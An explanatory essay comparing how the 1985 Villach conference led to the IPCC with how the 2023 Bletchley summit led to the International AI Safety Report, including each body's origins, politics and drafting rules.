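# International AI risk assessment compared with climate: from Villach to the IPCC, and from Bletchley to the UN scientific panel

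## What happened at Villach in 1985, and why is it called a turning point?

From 9 to 15 October 1985, 89 scientists met in Villach, a town in the Austrian Alps, and agreed that greenhouse gases could warm the world by several degrees. A "Villach moment", for climate or for AI, is when experts from many countries first state jointly that a risk is serious enough for governments to act on. The history of international climate reports, in which specialists review the research for governments, usually begins with this meeting. The best-known reports come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988. Artificial intelligence got its own international reports after a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The climate reports began about four decades earlier, so their history offers some guide to what the AI reports might achieve.

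### How people judge a scientific assessment

Skodvin's *Origin and Design*, a history of the IPCC's beginnings, adopts a definition of scientific assessment in which assessors review what experts know about a specific problem, judge the quality of the evidence, and offer findings that bear on a solution. They do no new research. Offering findings that bear on a solution distinguishes an assessment from an ordinary literature review. It also tends to cause trouble, because such findings usually affect somebody's interests.

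Skodvin also stresses the difference between "international" and "intergovernmental". The members of an intergovernmental body are states, which decide its rules, accept its reports and nominate the scientists who take part, sometimes for reasons other than scientific merit. The members of an independent expert body are individuals who serve in a personal capacity, whoever appointed them. The sponsor does not determine which kind of body it is. Two of Villach's three sponsors were intergovernmental organisations, but the scientists there did not represent their governments.

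An assessment can be right and still have no effect. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) explains why by naming three qualities that an assessment needs. Credibility means that its users think the science is sound. Legitimacy means that they think the process was fair and took their values and concerns seriously. Salience, or relevance, means that the findings answer the users' own questions at a time when they can use the answers. Each audience judges these qualities for itself, so the US Congress and a farmer in Zimbabwe may judge the same document quite differently.

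Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must reach some minimum on all three qualities with several audiences at once. Their example is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it addressed questions they did not care about. Improving one quality can also weaken another. Involving officials makes scientists more likely to address useful questions, but it can also make the science look political.

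The argument appeared in a scientific journal the next year as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), and people who study assessments still use its three terms. The working paper rests on case studies of water management, crop research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and Cash and colleagues concede that they can show only that minimum levels exist, not what they are. The scheme is therefore better at explaining a failure afterwards than at predicting one. Two of the working paper's six authors, William Clark and Jill Jäger, took part in the 1985 Villach conference, for which Clark wrote a keynote paper, *On the Practical Implications of the Carbon Dioxide Question*.

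### From the first Villach meeting to the second

The basic physics was old by then. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius described the warming effect of carbon dioxide from human activity, and from the late 1950s Charles Keeling's measurements showed that the gas was building up in the air. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The same year the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that links national weather services, brought more than 300 experts to Geneva for the first World Climate Conference. In their declaration, which appears in WMO's *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* (1979), they spoke of foreseeing and preventing harmful man-made changes in climate, but in practice they recommended more research, and few people outside the field noticed.

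WMO then held a series of meetings in Villach with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin chaired the first meeting, in 1980. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who attended, told the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, that this was when the scientists convinced themselves the problem was serious.

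They gave everyone else a milder message. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) recounts that they thought serious effects probable enough to justify an international research programme, but considered any plan for managing carbon dioxide premature. Bolin recalled that on the train home he and other participants discussed the need for something wider, deeper and more international.

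From 1982 a group at the International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm prepared a new assessment for ICSU's Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), mostly with UNEP's money. Bolin edited the 541-page volume with three colleagues, including Jäger, and it was published in 1986 as *The Greenhouse effect, climatic change, and ecosystems*. It is usually called SCOPE 29 because it was number 29 in the committee's series. A smaller Villach meeting in 1983 brought biologists and climate modellers together to discuss effects on ecosystems and society, and left the main estimates almost unchanged.

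The October 1985 conference met to consider the SCOPE 29 findings and decide what to do about them. Its participants came from 29 countries, rich and poor. According to Franz, UNEP and WMO mostly picked scientists who worked for governments or under contract to them, while ICSU mostly picked academics, and the organisers asked all of them to set aside their national policy positions. James Bruce, a senior official of Canada's weather service, chaired the conference. He remembered that they spent one day on the science, with very little dissent, because the participants regarded SCOPE 29 as the best assessment available.

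Later accounts sometimes confuse the book with the conference, and name Bolin as the 1985 chairman or as the author of a 500-page conference report. The conference's own document, WMO's *Report of the International Conference on the Assessment of the Role* (1986), has 78 pages and names Bruce as chairman.

### The other greenhouse gases

Until the mid-1980s, most people who worked on climate change called it "the carbon dioxide problem". But methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans also trap heat. They are far scarcer in the air than carbon dioxide, but most of them trap much more heat per molecule, and their concentrations were rising. Towards the end of the SCOPE work, a 1985 paper by the climate scientist V. Ramanathan and colleagues gave strong evidence that these trace gases together could cause about as much warming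 as carbon dioxide.

Counting the other trace gases brought the projected warming forward. The field's standard benchmark is a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. Scientists can convert each trace gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap the same heat, then add up the results. Once the total matches the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, the world is committed to the warming a doubling would cause, even though carbon dioxide itself is still well short of doubling. The SCOPE report projected that carbon dioxide alone would double around 2050 if emissions grew fast, near the end of the century in a middle scenario, and after 2100 if they grew slowly. With the other gases included, the equivalent of a doubling could come as early as 2030.

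Bruce called this "the biggest buzz of the conference". Jäger remembered suddenly realizing that a problem people had placed a hundred years away would arrive within the next generation. According to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026), an online history of climate research, the warming would come twice as fast as scientists had thought.

That factor compares the earliest date for all the gases with a middle or late date for carbon dioxide alone. If the earliest date is used for both, the wait from 1985 shrinks from about 65 years to about 45. That is less than a halving, but still a large change for anyone planning a dam.

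The size of the trace gases' contribution was also less settled than the retellings suggest. The SCOPE report put their effect on temperature at about half that of carbon dioxide. The conference participants described them as already almost as important as carbon dioxide, and a UNEP paper on the ozone layer said their effect might equal or exceed that of carbon dioxide. The estimates may differ partly because they counted different things, such as the gases already in the air versus each year's additions. The SCOPE report also warned that the data on these gases were too poor to support decisions on how to limit them.

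### What the participants told governments

The participants' conclusions about warming were close to those in the SCOPE book, and slightly more cautious where they differed. They expected 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, where the book's range reached 5.5 °C, and a sea-level rise of 20 to 140 centimetres, where the book's range reached 165. They found the warming already observed consistent with the increase in greenhouse gases but did not attribute it to the gases alone. Even so, they thought the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history.

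Their statement opened with a conclusion about planning. Governments and companies were designing irrigation schemes, hydroelectric dams, coastal defences and energy systems on the assumption that past climate was a reliable guide to the future, and the participants wrote that this was "no longer a good assumption". Several of those present credited the passage to Bruce, who had a practical reason for it. An official from the province of Alberta had asked him whether rescuing drought-stricken farms was throwing good money after bad if the area was going to be dry from now on. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the conclusion was plainly relevant, because it gave officials who had never thought about the atmosphere a reason to care about the finding.

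The participants also linked climate change with acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, since burning less coal or releasing fewer CFCs would help with more than one of these problems. They told governments that some warming now looked inevitable, but that policies on energy conservation, fossil fuels and greenhouse gas emissions could "profoundly" affect its speed and extent.

Their recommendations were more tentative. They wanted governments to take the findings into account, and scientists and policymakers to begin working together on possible responses. They also asked UNEP, WMO and ICSU to ensure that periodic assessments continued and to set up a small task force on greenhouse gases, which should "initiate if necessary, consideration of a global convention", meaning a treaty. Both "if necessary" and "consideration" hedged the request. But five years earlier, participants at a Villach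 meeting with the same sponsors had thought it too soon to plan for managing carbon dioxide at all.

### Why 1985 and not 1980

On Franz's reading, scientists in 1985 had much the same facts as before but were willing to draw a different policy conclusion from them. Franz compared the assessments one by one and found little support for the usual explanation, that the science had matured and the experts had at last reached a consensus. The 1.5 to 4.5 °C range was the same in 1979, 1980 and 1985. If anything, the SCOPE report gave a wider uncertainty and a slightly later date for the doubling of carbon dioxide than earlier assessments had. The point about the other gases had been in the scientific literature for a decade.

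The best evidence for this is that Thomas Malone changed his mind. He chaired the US National Research Council board whose carbon dioxide committee wrote a 1983 report. The committee discussed the other greenhouse gases and still advised "caution not panic". At Villach, Malone announced that he had reversed his position and that it was time to start the long and tedious work of framing a convention. He cited the other greenhouse gases as the decade's most important development, but the committee had written about them two years earlier, so they can hardly be the only reason he changed his mind.

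Malone also cited ozone. The 1983 committee had doubted that countries could agree on a global environmental policy in any reasonable time, and had listed the ozone layer among the discouraging examples. But in March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who ran UNEP, wanted to repeat the success with climate. At Villach he urged the participants to recommend a coordinating committee and to open a debate on a radical shift away from fossil fuels. The scientists now had a sponsor who was asking for policy advice and a recent example of such advice leading to an international agreement.

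The choice of participants also mattered. Many were biologists, engineers and other specialists who had not followed climate research, so the trace-gas result was new to them. Because they attended as individuals, they were not bound by any government's position. Franz considers this freedom a major reason the conclusions were bold. It also weakened the meeting's legitimacy, because officials who had no part in the process could later object that it did not represent them.

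The American Institute of Physics calls the conference a "historic turning point". That seems a fair description of what scientists were prepared to tell governments, but it is wrong about the science, and whether it is right about immediate influence depends on the country. *Forty years ago today (Oct 15, 1985) a clear loud climate warning* (2025), an article on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays, traces effects in Australia, Canada and the United States but hardly any in Britain, where the climate scientist Tom Wigley dismissed Villach as a "waffly non-event" whose influence others had grossly exaggerated.

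Newspapers ignored the meeting at the time. The participants had asked for their documents to be widely distributed, but the conference's leaders made no effort to do so, and Bruce recalled that WMO and UNEP used the report mainly as an internal paper. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) places climate change's arrival in the news media right after Villach, but this probably refers to coverage that began some months later. The *Washington Post* ran "A Dire Forecast for 'Greenhouse' Earth" in June 1986. Meanwhile, Bolin, Tolba and a few others carried the recommendations by hand to the heads of the scientific organisations, and by July 1986 the three sponsors had their task force, a six-member committee called the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases.

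## How did the Villach warning lead to an intergovernmental panel by 1988?

The Villach scientists had asked for a small task force of experts, not a panel of governments. The idea of an intergovernmental panel came from the US government in 1986, as a compromise between agencies that disagreed about how to answer a letter from Tolba, the head of UNEP. UNEP and WMO took up the idea in May and June 1987, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988.

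### Tolba's push for a treaty

UNEP's 1985 long-range plan already called for a climate convention. After Villach, Tolba began discussing one with WMO and ICSU, the conference's other two sponsors. He also wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz, urging the United States to act.

Agrawala explains that the American reply mattered so much because the United States had the most experience of climate research and assessment, emitted the most greenhouse gases, and was the largest funder of the UN system, which gave it influence in both UNEP and WMO. But its agencies had reached very different conclusions. In 1983, the year of the National Research Council's cautious report, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a study that raised the prospect of catastrophic warming. Hecht and Tirpak, in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), liken the Council's report to a flashing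 yellow light and the EPA's to a flashing red one.

### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

The three sponsors acted before the Americans did. Each nominated two experts to the July 1986 task force, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG). Agrawala lists the six as Bolin; Gordon Goodman, who ran the Beijer Institute in Stockholm; the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe; the Canadian climatologist Kenneth Hare; the Soviet physicist Georgy Golitsyn; and the Egyptian ecologist Mohamed Kassas. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes a policy expert who mentions "seven experts" without naming them. Six is almost certainly right, since it matches Agrawala's list, the two nominations from each sponsor, and the number Skodvin gives.

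The members were eminent, but they had no budget, and nobody had specified which questions they should cover. They did not have to report to the three sponsors' governing bodies or to national governments. One close observer compared them to private consultants working for the heads of the three organisations. Bolin, who had taken part in almost every international climate assessment since 1970, told Agrawala that he had felt very ambivalent about a group with "no money and no muscle". INGSA (2023), a network for people who advise governments on science, also describes the group as underfunded and arguably too far from policymaking to be effective.

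The group also had a legitimacy problem, because six people could not represent the whole world, however good their science was. In the mid-1980s the climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked Bolin whether another assessment was worth the effort. According to Skodvin, Bolin answered that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments that their own scientists and policymakers had played no part in. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked.

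The AGGG's one lasting effect was to give official backing to a more activist circle of experts. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, Michael Oppenheimer considers this perhaps its main accomplishment. He was then at the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, and belonged to the circle himself, along with Goodman, the ecologist George Woodwell, and Clark and Jäger from the 1985 conference. They wanted a framework convention, a general treaty that governments can later fill in with specific commitments.

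In 1987 the AGGG used money that Goodman had obtained from a private foundation to sponsor two linked workshops, at Villach in September and at Bellagio, Italy, in November. The Villach workshop was separate from the series of meetings held there between 1980 and 1985, and several AGGG members were too busy to have much say in either event. The participants proposed that policymakers set maximum rates of 0.1 °C of warming and between 20 and 50 millimetres of sea-level rise per decade.

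Agrawala argues that these limits had little scientific basis, because ecosystems and societies vary too much for a single threshold to suit them all, and that deciding which rate of warming is tolerable is a value judgement that scientists have no special qualification to make. The workshops' results did not appear in full until 1990, when the IPCC's first report overshadowed them. The AGGG met for the last time that year, though nobody formally abolished it.

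### What each American agency wanted

In Washington, Tolba's letter went to the Policy Board of the National Climate Program, which included the agencies concerned with climate. Most of what historians know about the board's debate comes from Hecht and Tirpak, and both Agrawala and Skodvin rely on them. Hecht and Tirpak were not neutral observers, since both were EPA officials when they wrote and Alan Hecht had earlier worked on a plan for the panel at the National Climate Program Office.

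Most agencies on the board opposed negotiating a climate convention. The Department of Energy also objected to the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". That wording is Hecht and Tirpak's paraphrase, though later accounts often present it as the department's own. Agrawala suspects some professional jealousy. The department was producing its own climate assessment, which competed with the Villach series for many of the same scientists, and its officials had tried to promote their work at the 1985 conference with little success. An assessment run by governments would give official experts the role they had lacked at Villach.

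The White House and senior officials elsewhere wanted to delay action. They considered the evidence for warming too inconsistent and incomplete to justify policies that would probably be expensive. They saw an assessment as a way to "buy time", because nobody could reasonably demand action while the governments' own experts were still studying the problem.

The EPA and the State Department supported the idea of a convention. They had worked together on the ozone negotiations, where an international scientific assessment had helped countries agree, and hoped to repeat this with climate. They suggested that governments first prepare an assessment to settle the disputed science. Governments that had taken part in the study would find it harder to reject the results and easier to join a treaty later.

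So the agencies agreed to propose an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing climate change, without having to agree on what it would find. The sceptics could use weak evidence to justify doing nothing, and the EPA and the State Department could use strong evidence to argue for a treaty.

The choice of sponsors was also a compromise. WMO was the obvious home for an assessment of climate science but lacked expertise on policy responses, which was a reason to include UNEP. The Americans were wary of Tolba, who had antagonised several of their Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and did not want him to have the same control over climate. They therefore proposed that WMO and UNEP sponsor the new body jointly. ICSU dropped out. It was more interested in research than in policy, and as a non-governmental federation it did not fit easily into an intergovernmental body.

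Fear of activist scientists may also have influenced the Americans. Bill Nitze, a State Department official, told Oppenheimer in a letter some years later that the government had seen the IPCC partly as a way to stop the circle around the AGGG from controlling the policy agenda. AIP similarly says that conservatives in the Reagan administration, who might have been expected to oppose a prestigious new climate body, were more afraid of what the AGGG's independent scientists might say.

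The activism is a more plausible reason for American officials' continued support of the panel in 1987 and 1988 than for the original proposal. The Policy Board debated Tolba's letter during 1986, when the AGGG was at most a few months old and had hardly done anything. American officials could already object to its design or worry about its plans, but the first of the activists' workshops did not take place until September 1987.

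### From the WMO resolutions to the invitation

The United States sent its proposal to WMO's secretariat, and the proposal helped to shape the resolutions that followed. In May 1987 the WMO Congress, where all member states are represented, asked the smaller Executive Council to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases. About a week later the Council asked WMO's Secretary-General to work with Tolba on an intergovernmental mechanism to assess the size, timing and possible effects of climate change.

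UNEP's member governments gave their support on 17 June 1987. Their decision, *Global climate change* (1987), attributes the request for an "ad hoc intergovernmental mechanism" to the WMO Congress, while Agrawala attributes it to the Council. Either way, governments had endorsed the idea in both organisations by mid-June but had not yet committed to a particular body. UNEP's governments understood that WMO's Secretary-General was to "explore and, after appropriate consultation with Governments, to establish" the mechanism.

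Over the following months, officials in several US agencies drafted and redrafted the details, mostly out of public view. Hecht, Bo Döös (a Swedish meteorologist) and others at the National Climate Program Office produced one early plan. Döös had worked with an intergovernmental panel for a global weather experiment in the 1970s, and he proposed a similar one for climate. In the version that emerged, the panel would include representatives from the countries that contributed most to climate work and from every region, with international organisations as observers.

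The United States never formally submitted this plan, partly because its permanent representative at WMO disliked it. WMO officials knew the contents anyway and discussed them with UNEP. On 25 March 1988 WMO's Secretary-General, G. O. P. Obasi, sent member governments a slightly modified version and asked whether they wished to join an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". In May N. Sundararaman, a US government scientist on loan to WMO, became the panel's secretary.

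WMO's Executive Council formally agreed to establish the panel in *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988). It left the choice of representatives to "sovereign governments", but recommended people of the highest possible rank who knew about science, the environment and related policy. If a government sent someone from its weather service, the Council preferred that it send the head. The AGGG had never had this kind of access to policymakers.

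These steps explain why histories give different founding dates. Skodvin dates the IPCC's establishment to the Council's 1987 resolution, whereas the IPCC (2007), in a summary of its founding documents, dates it to the 1988 resolution.

### Did Toronto and the hot summer create the panel?

A popular account treats the IPCC as governments' response to the events of the summer of 1988. That summer the United States had severe heat and, in the upper Midwest, its worst drought in 50 years. The NASA climate modeller James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the decade's unusual warmth was due to greenhouse gases and not to chance. In June about 300 people, most of them invited experts, attended the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere in Toronto. They called for an international framework convention and for a cut in emissions to 20 per cent below the 1988 level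 by 2005. According to AIP, emissions had risen by more than a third by then. The IPCC met for the first time in November 1988.

Oppenheimer, one of the participants, wrote in 1989 that the Bellagio workshop had provided a basis for the Toronto recommendations, which in turn helped spur the creation of the IPCC. A review of climate governance research for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, also counts the heat wave among the things that prompted governments to act on climate.

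Agrawala's dates rule this out as an explanation for the decision to create a panel. US agencies proposed an intergovernmental assessment in 1986. The WMO and UNEP resolutions came in May and June 1987, a year before Toronto and several months before the 1987 Villach and Bellagio workshops. Governments received their invitations to the IPCC three months before the Toronto conference opened, and the panel already had a secretary by then. Oppenheimer's later account, written after the IPCC shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, fits this chronology better. It begins with Tolba's letter and treats American support as probably critical.

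The link from the Bellagio workshop to the Toronto conference is also doubtful. UNEP's governments welcomed Canada's plan for the conference, including its title and month, in June 1987, but AIP traces the planning to the workshop, which took place that November. The workshop could still have influenced the discussions at Toronto.

The Toronto conference and the summer heat probably made governments take the panel more seriously. Agrawala accepts that they might have raised interest in it once it existed, and Franz includes extreme weather in the United States among the developments that drew international attention to climate change. In September 1988 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, described global warming as a key issue in a speech to the Royal Society, becoming the first major world leader to take a firm position on it. Two months later 35 governments sent representatives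 to the IPCC's first session. The panel would have existed even after a cool summer, but it is impossible to say how many governments would have attended.

### Three working groups

The panel held its first session in Geneva from 9 to 11 November 1988. Delegates chose Bolin as chairman, and representatives of Saudi Arabia and Nigeria took the posts below him. The delegates then had to decide how to divide the work, which depended on how much the panel was supposed to cover.

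A report on the physical science alone would have been quicker to write and probably more authoritative, because estimates of the damage from warming are less certain than estimates of the warming itself, and estimates of policy costs are less certain still. Agrawala gives two reasons for the wider scope. First, this would be the first official international assessment of climate change, so it made sense to look at the whole problem. Second, Sundararaman, who helped to draft the 1987 resolution, had begun his career on a broad American study of the same kind in the early 1970s and thought it the best model.

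That resolution covered the science and the effects of climate change. WMO and UNEP added policy responses in 1988, and the Executive Council gave the panel the job of "formulating realistic response strategies". This went beyond assessment in the usual sense. Malta's government went further still in a draft resolution for the UN General Assembly, calling on the panel to make recommendations on legal instruments and on elements for a future climate convention.

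Malta's proposal raised the question of whether the IPCC needed five working groups. Tolba suggested three in his opening speech, and most delegations agreed:

| Working group | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| I | Science of climate change | John Houghton, United Kingdom |
| II | Environmental and socio-economic effects | Yuri Izrael, Soviet Union |
| III | Response strategies, including legal questions | Frederick Bernthal, United States |

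Governments had agreed on the chairs beforehand, after another argument among the American agencies. Hecht and Tirpak report that the scientific agencies, including NASA, wanted the United States to lead the science group, while the EPA and the State Department wanted it to lead the policy group. The EPA and the State Department won, and Bernthal was himself a State Department official.

Chairing Working Group III gave the United States considerable influence over the most political part of the work. In 1988 governments had no other forum for negotiating about climate, so they brought their arguments over what to do to this group. According to research Skodvin cites, the Americans used their position to show that their domestic measures were working and that further action was not urgent. But Skodvin suggests that the arrangement also protected the scientists, because governments could fight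 over policy in one group and leave the others to assess the evidence. The protection was only partial, since all governments had to accept a report's wording before the panel could issue it.

In February 1989 the panel's Bureau, a coordinating committee of 15 countries, met to plan the first report. According to the IPCC (1989), 50 scientists from 20 countries had already helped Houghton's group draft an outline. They planned about 200 pages based on earlier assessments and newer research, without new climate model runs, plus a 20-page summary for policymakers. The Bureau liked the idea of a summary and asked the other two groups to write one as well. It set August 1990 as the deadline for a complete draft.

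Broad participation was harder to arrange than the timetable. Working Group II had named twelve people to lead its five subject areas, of whom five were Soviet and only two, from India and Algeria, came from developing countries. Tolba warned the Bureau that the panel's success depended on involving scientists from as many governments as possible. Obasi said that developing countries fully understood the seriousness of climate change and mainly lacked the money to take part.

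### Could it have happened differently?

Agrawala also considers what else governments might have done after Villach. They could have skipped further assessment and negotiated a treaty at once, as Tolba wanted. The climate science was at least as good as the evidence on ozone when governments adopted the 1985 convention, and probably much better than the evidence on acid rain when they signed a treaty on that in 1979. On those precedents, countries could have agreed on at least a framework treaty with no required cuts.

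In Agrawala's view, politics prevented Villach from leading directly to a climate treaty. A serious response to climate change would eventually mean restructuring the energy supply of most economies, rich and poor, so a treaty needed wide support from governments. The experts at Villach came mostly from developed countries and represented no government. For both acid rain and ozone, a coalition of influential governments had backed the idea of a treaty before negotiations began, but climate change had no such coalition in 1985.

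The lack of a coalition seems the best of these explanations. A framework alone would not have required anyone to cut emissions, so the cost of cuts explains why there was no framework only if governments were already thinking about the cuts that might follow. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba during the ozone talks, thought governments had learned from that experience. He told Agrawala that "politics caught up with ozone, climate change was born in politics", and that a small, informal assessment led by scientists could not work a second time.

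The sponsors could also have kept the AGGG and strengthened it with a budget, a clear mandate and additional members to cover more disciplines. But governments would still have had no part in choosing its questions or reviewing its answers. The Energy Department gave that as its objection to Villach, and by Bolin's account many developing countries objected to earlier assessments for much the same reason.

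Whether the panel could have come sooner is harder to judge. WMO set up expert panels on climate change in 1974 and 1975, the second at the request of the UN General Assembly, but Agrawala considers the science then too sketchy to interest policymakers. By 1979 the evidence was enough to arouse interest, but not serious international concern. On this view, the first real opportunity came just after Villach in 1985. The sponsors could have gone straight to an intergovernmental panel and saved up to 20 months, though Agrawala is impressed by how quickly they corrected their mistake.

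Franz found that the science changed little between 1979 and 1985, which casts some doubt on the claim that 1979 was too early. If Franz is right, the main obstacle in 1979 was not a lack of research. Scientists were not yet willing to tell governments to prepare a response, and no one in Tolba's position was pressing them to.

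## What did the Bletchley summit commission, and how is the International AI Safety Report made?

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a report on what research had shown about the risks of the most advanced AI. The British government commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. Governments nominate experts who comment on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers he appoints decide the text. They have published two full editions of what is now called the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025 and February 2026, plus an interim version and two short updates.

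### Earlier plans for an "IPCC for AI"

Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron proposed an AI counterpart to the IPCC about five years before Bletchley. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they called for an international study group that could become "a global point of reference" for research on AI. In December 2018 they announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which they modelled on the IPCC, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*.

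The panel only partly resembled the IPCC. Under a mission statement from the Canadian Prime Minister's office, it was to support and guide "the responsible adoption of AI". The IPCC's founders wanted to know how serious a problem was, whereas this panel would help countries adopt a technology their leaders already wanted. Its possible topics ranged from data privacy to the future of work. It would write assessments when its members requested them, and companies and civil society groups would take part alongside scientists.

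Trudeau and Macron hoped to set the panel up through the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, but the United States refused to join. The Trump administration argued that too much attention to regulation would hold back American innovation. By early 2020 the other six had agreed to the panel, now called the Global Partnership on AI. The United States joined that May. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), US officials had apparently decided that staying out would give China too much influence. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said US officials had worked hard to make clear that the partnership would not set standards or make policy.

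A likely reason the partnership never became an IPCC for AI is that its original mandate gave it no central question to answer and no regular schedule of assessments. The condition that it set no standards does not explain this, since the IPCC sets none either. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* lists 15 founding members, without China, and describes Bengio as the star recruit. He would co-chair a working group on responsible AI. In July 2024, the partnership joined forces with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies (OECD, 2024).

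By then the idea of an AI panel had revived. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in spring 2023 three of the company's founders proposed an agency for "superintelligence" like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the proposal. Others then suggested bodies modelled on the IPCC or the UN's aviation agency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank. These bodies would do very different jobs, and an expert assessment can start much sooner than inspections, which require governments to agree on rules first.

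In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues sorted the options into four kinds of institution. One would set safety standards, one would spread access to AI, and one would carry out joint safety research. The fourth, a Commission on Frontier AI, would build expert agreement about opportunities and risks. They compared the Commission to the IPCC and wanted it to be intergovernmental too, but they expected difficulties because there was little research on advanced AI to review and governments might politicise the work. Ho worked at the AI company Google DeepMind, and the co-authors included Bengio and an OpenAI researcher.

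Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that the world should start with something like the IPCC and build from there. On 26 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a global panel of experts to report on the state of AI science. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said the way governments had set up the IPCC had inspired the idea.

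### What governments agreed at Bletchley

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, including government leaders, the heads of AI companies, academics and representatives of civil society. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration. New Zealand joined it the following year. Sunak said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought an agreement with it impossible.

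The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns most strongly about "frontier" AI, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. It describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People could misuse a model, or fail to keep control of one whose behaviour did not match their intentions. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said it was urgent to understand the risks better. Governments gave this warning themselves, whereas a similar warning at Villach had come from scientists who represented no government.

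The countries at Bletchley made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding, or to treat models as dangerous until proved safe. Participants left these ideas for later summits. They also disagreed about which risks to prioritize, and some saw AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality as an urgent threat too.

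The report was easier to support because nobody had to accept its conclusions in advance, and every country present welcomed it. Mexico also supported it, although it is not among the declaration's listed signatories. American agencies with opposite aims had agreed on a climate assessment in 1986 for much the same reason. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out a plan to summarise the best existing research on frontier AI before the next summit, without new studies or policy recommendations.

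Britain, the summit's host, chose the report's chair. Its science department commissioned Bengio, and Sunak announced the appointment together with the agreement on the report. By contrast, government delegates chose the IPCC's first chairman at the panel's first session. British officials mentioned Bengio's Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and his membership of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. He had also worked with the Global Partnership on AI and co-written the July 2023 proposal for a Commission, so few scientists probably knew the earlier plans better.

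### Who writes the report, and who has the last word?

The UK government published the rules for the first report on 1 February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. In a press release, it described them as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. The resemblance is clearest in the rules about evidence, which require the writers to say where experts agree, explain disagreements objectively, acknowledge the limits of the research they cite and remain neutral on policy.

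The chair first decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The second report had two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and a writing team of more than 30 people. They review published research, and because the field moves so quickly, they include papers that have not been peer reviewed. The rules require them to use only high-quality sources but do not define "high-quality".

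According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts of the second report's sections. The team then sent a combined draft to the senior advisers, 18 companies, civil society groups and the Expert Advisory Panel, through which governments take part. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which make some of the models the report assesses. The writers considered all the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

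Each country invited to Bletchley may nominate one panel member, as may the EU, the UN and the OECD. Not all nominees are government officials. In July 2025, Canada's was its chief science adviser and Brazil's was a university professor, according to the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second report, counts 29 nominating countries. The United States is not among them, although it signed the Bletchley declaration.

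Under the 2024 rules, the chair meets the panel at least twice for each report and tries to reach a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Panel members see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. Unlike government delegates approving an IPCC summary, they cannot block a sentence. They also agree to promote the findings in their own countries, so the report can reach governments that have not approved it.

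The two editions differ slightly on who makes the final decisions. The 2024 rules give the chair final authority over the wording. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the chair's leadership, and that the chair has ultimate responsibility. The difference hardly matters for governments, since they have no vote under either arrangement. By the definitions Skodvin uses, the report is the work of independent experts, with an advisory panel that governments nominate.

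The secretariat has less formal power but handles much of the process. It advises the chair on whom to appoint, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Officials at what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute ran it alone for the first report. For the second, they shared the work with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a suitable long-term international home.

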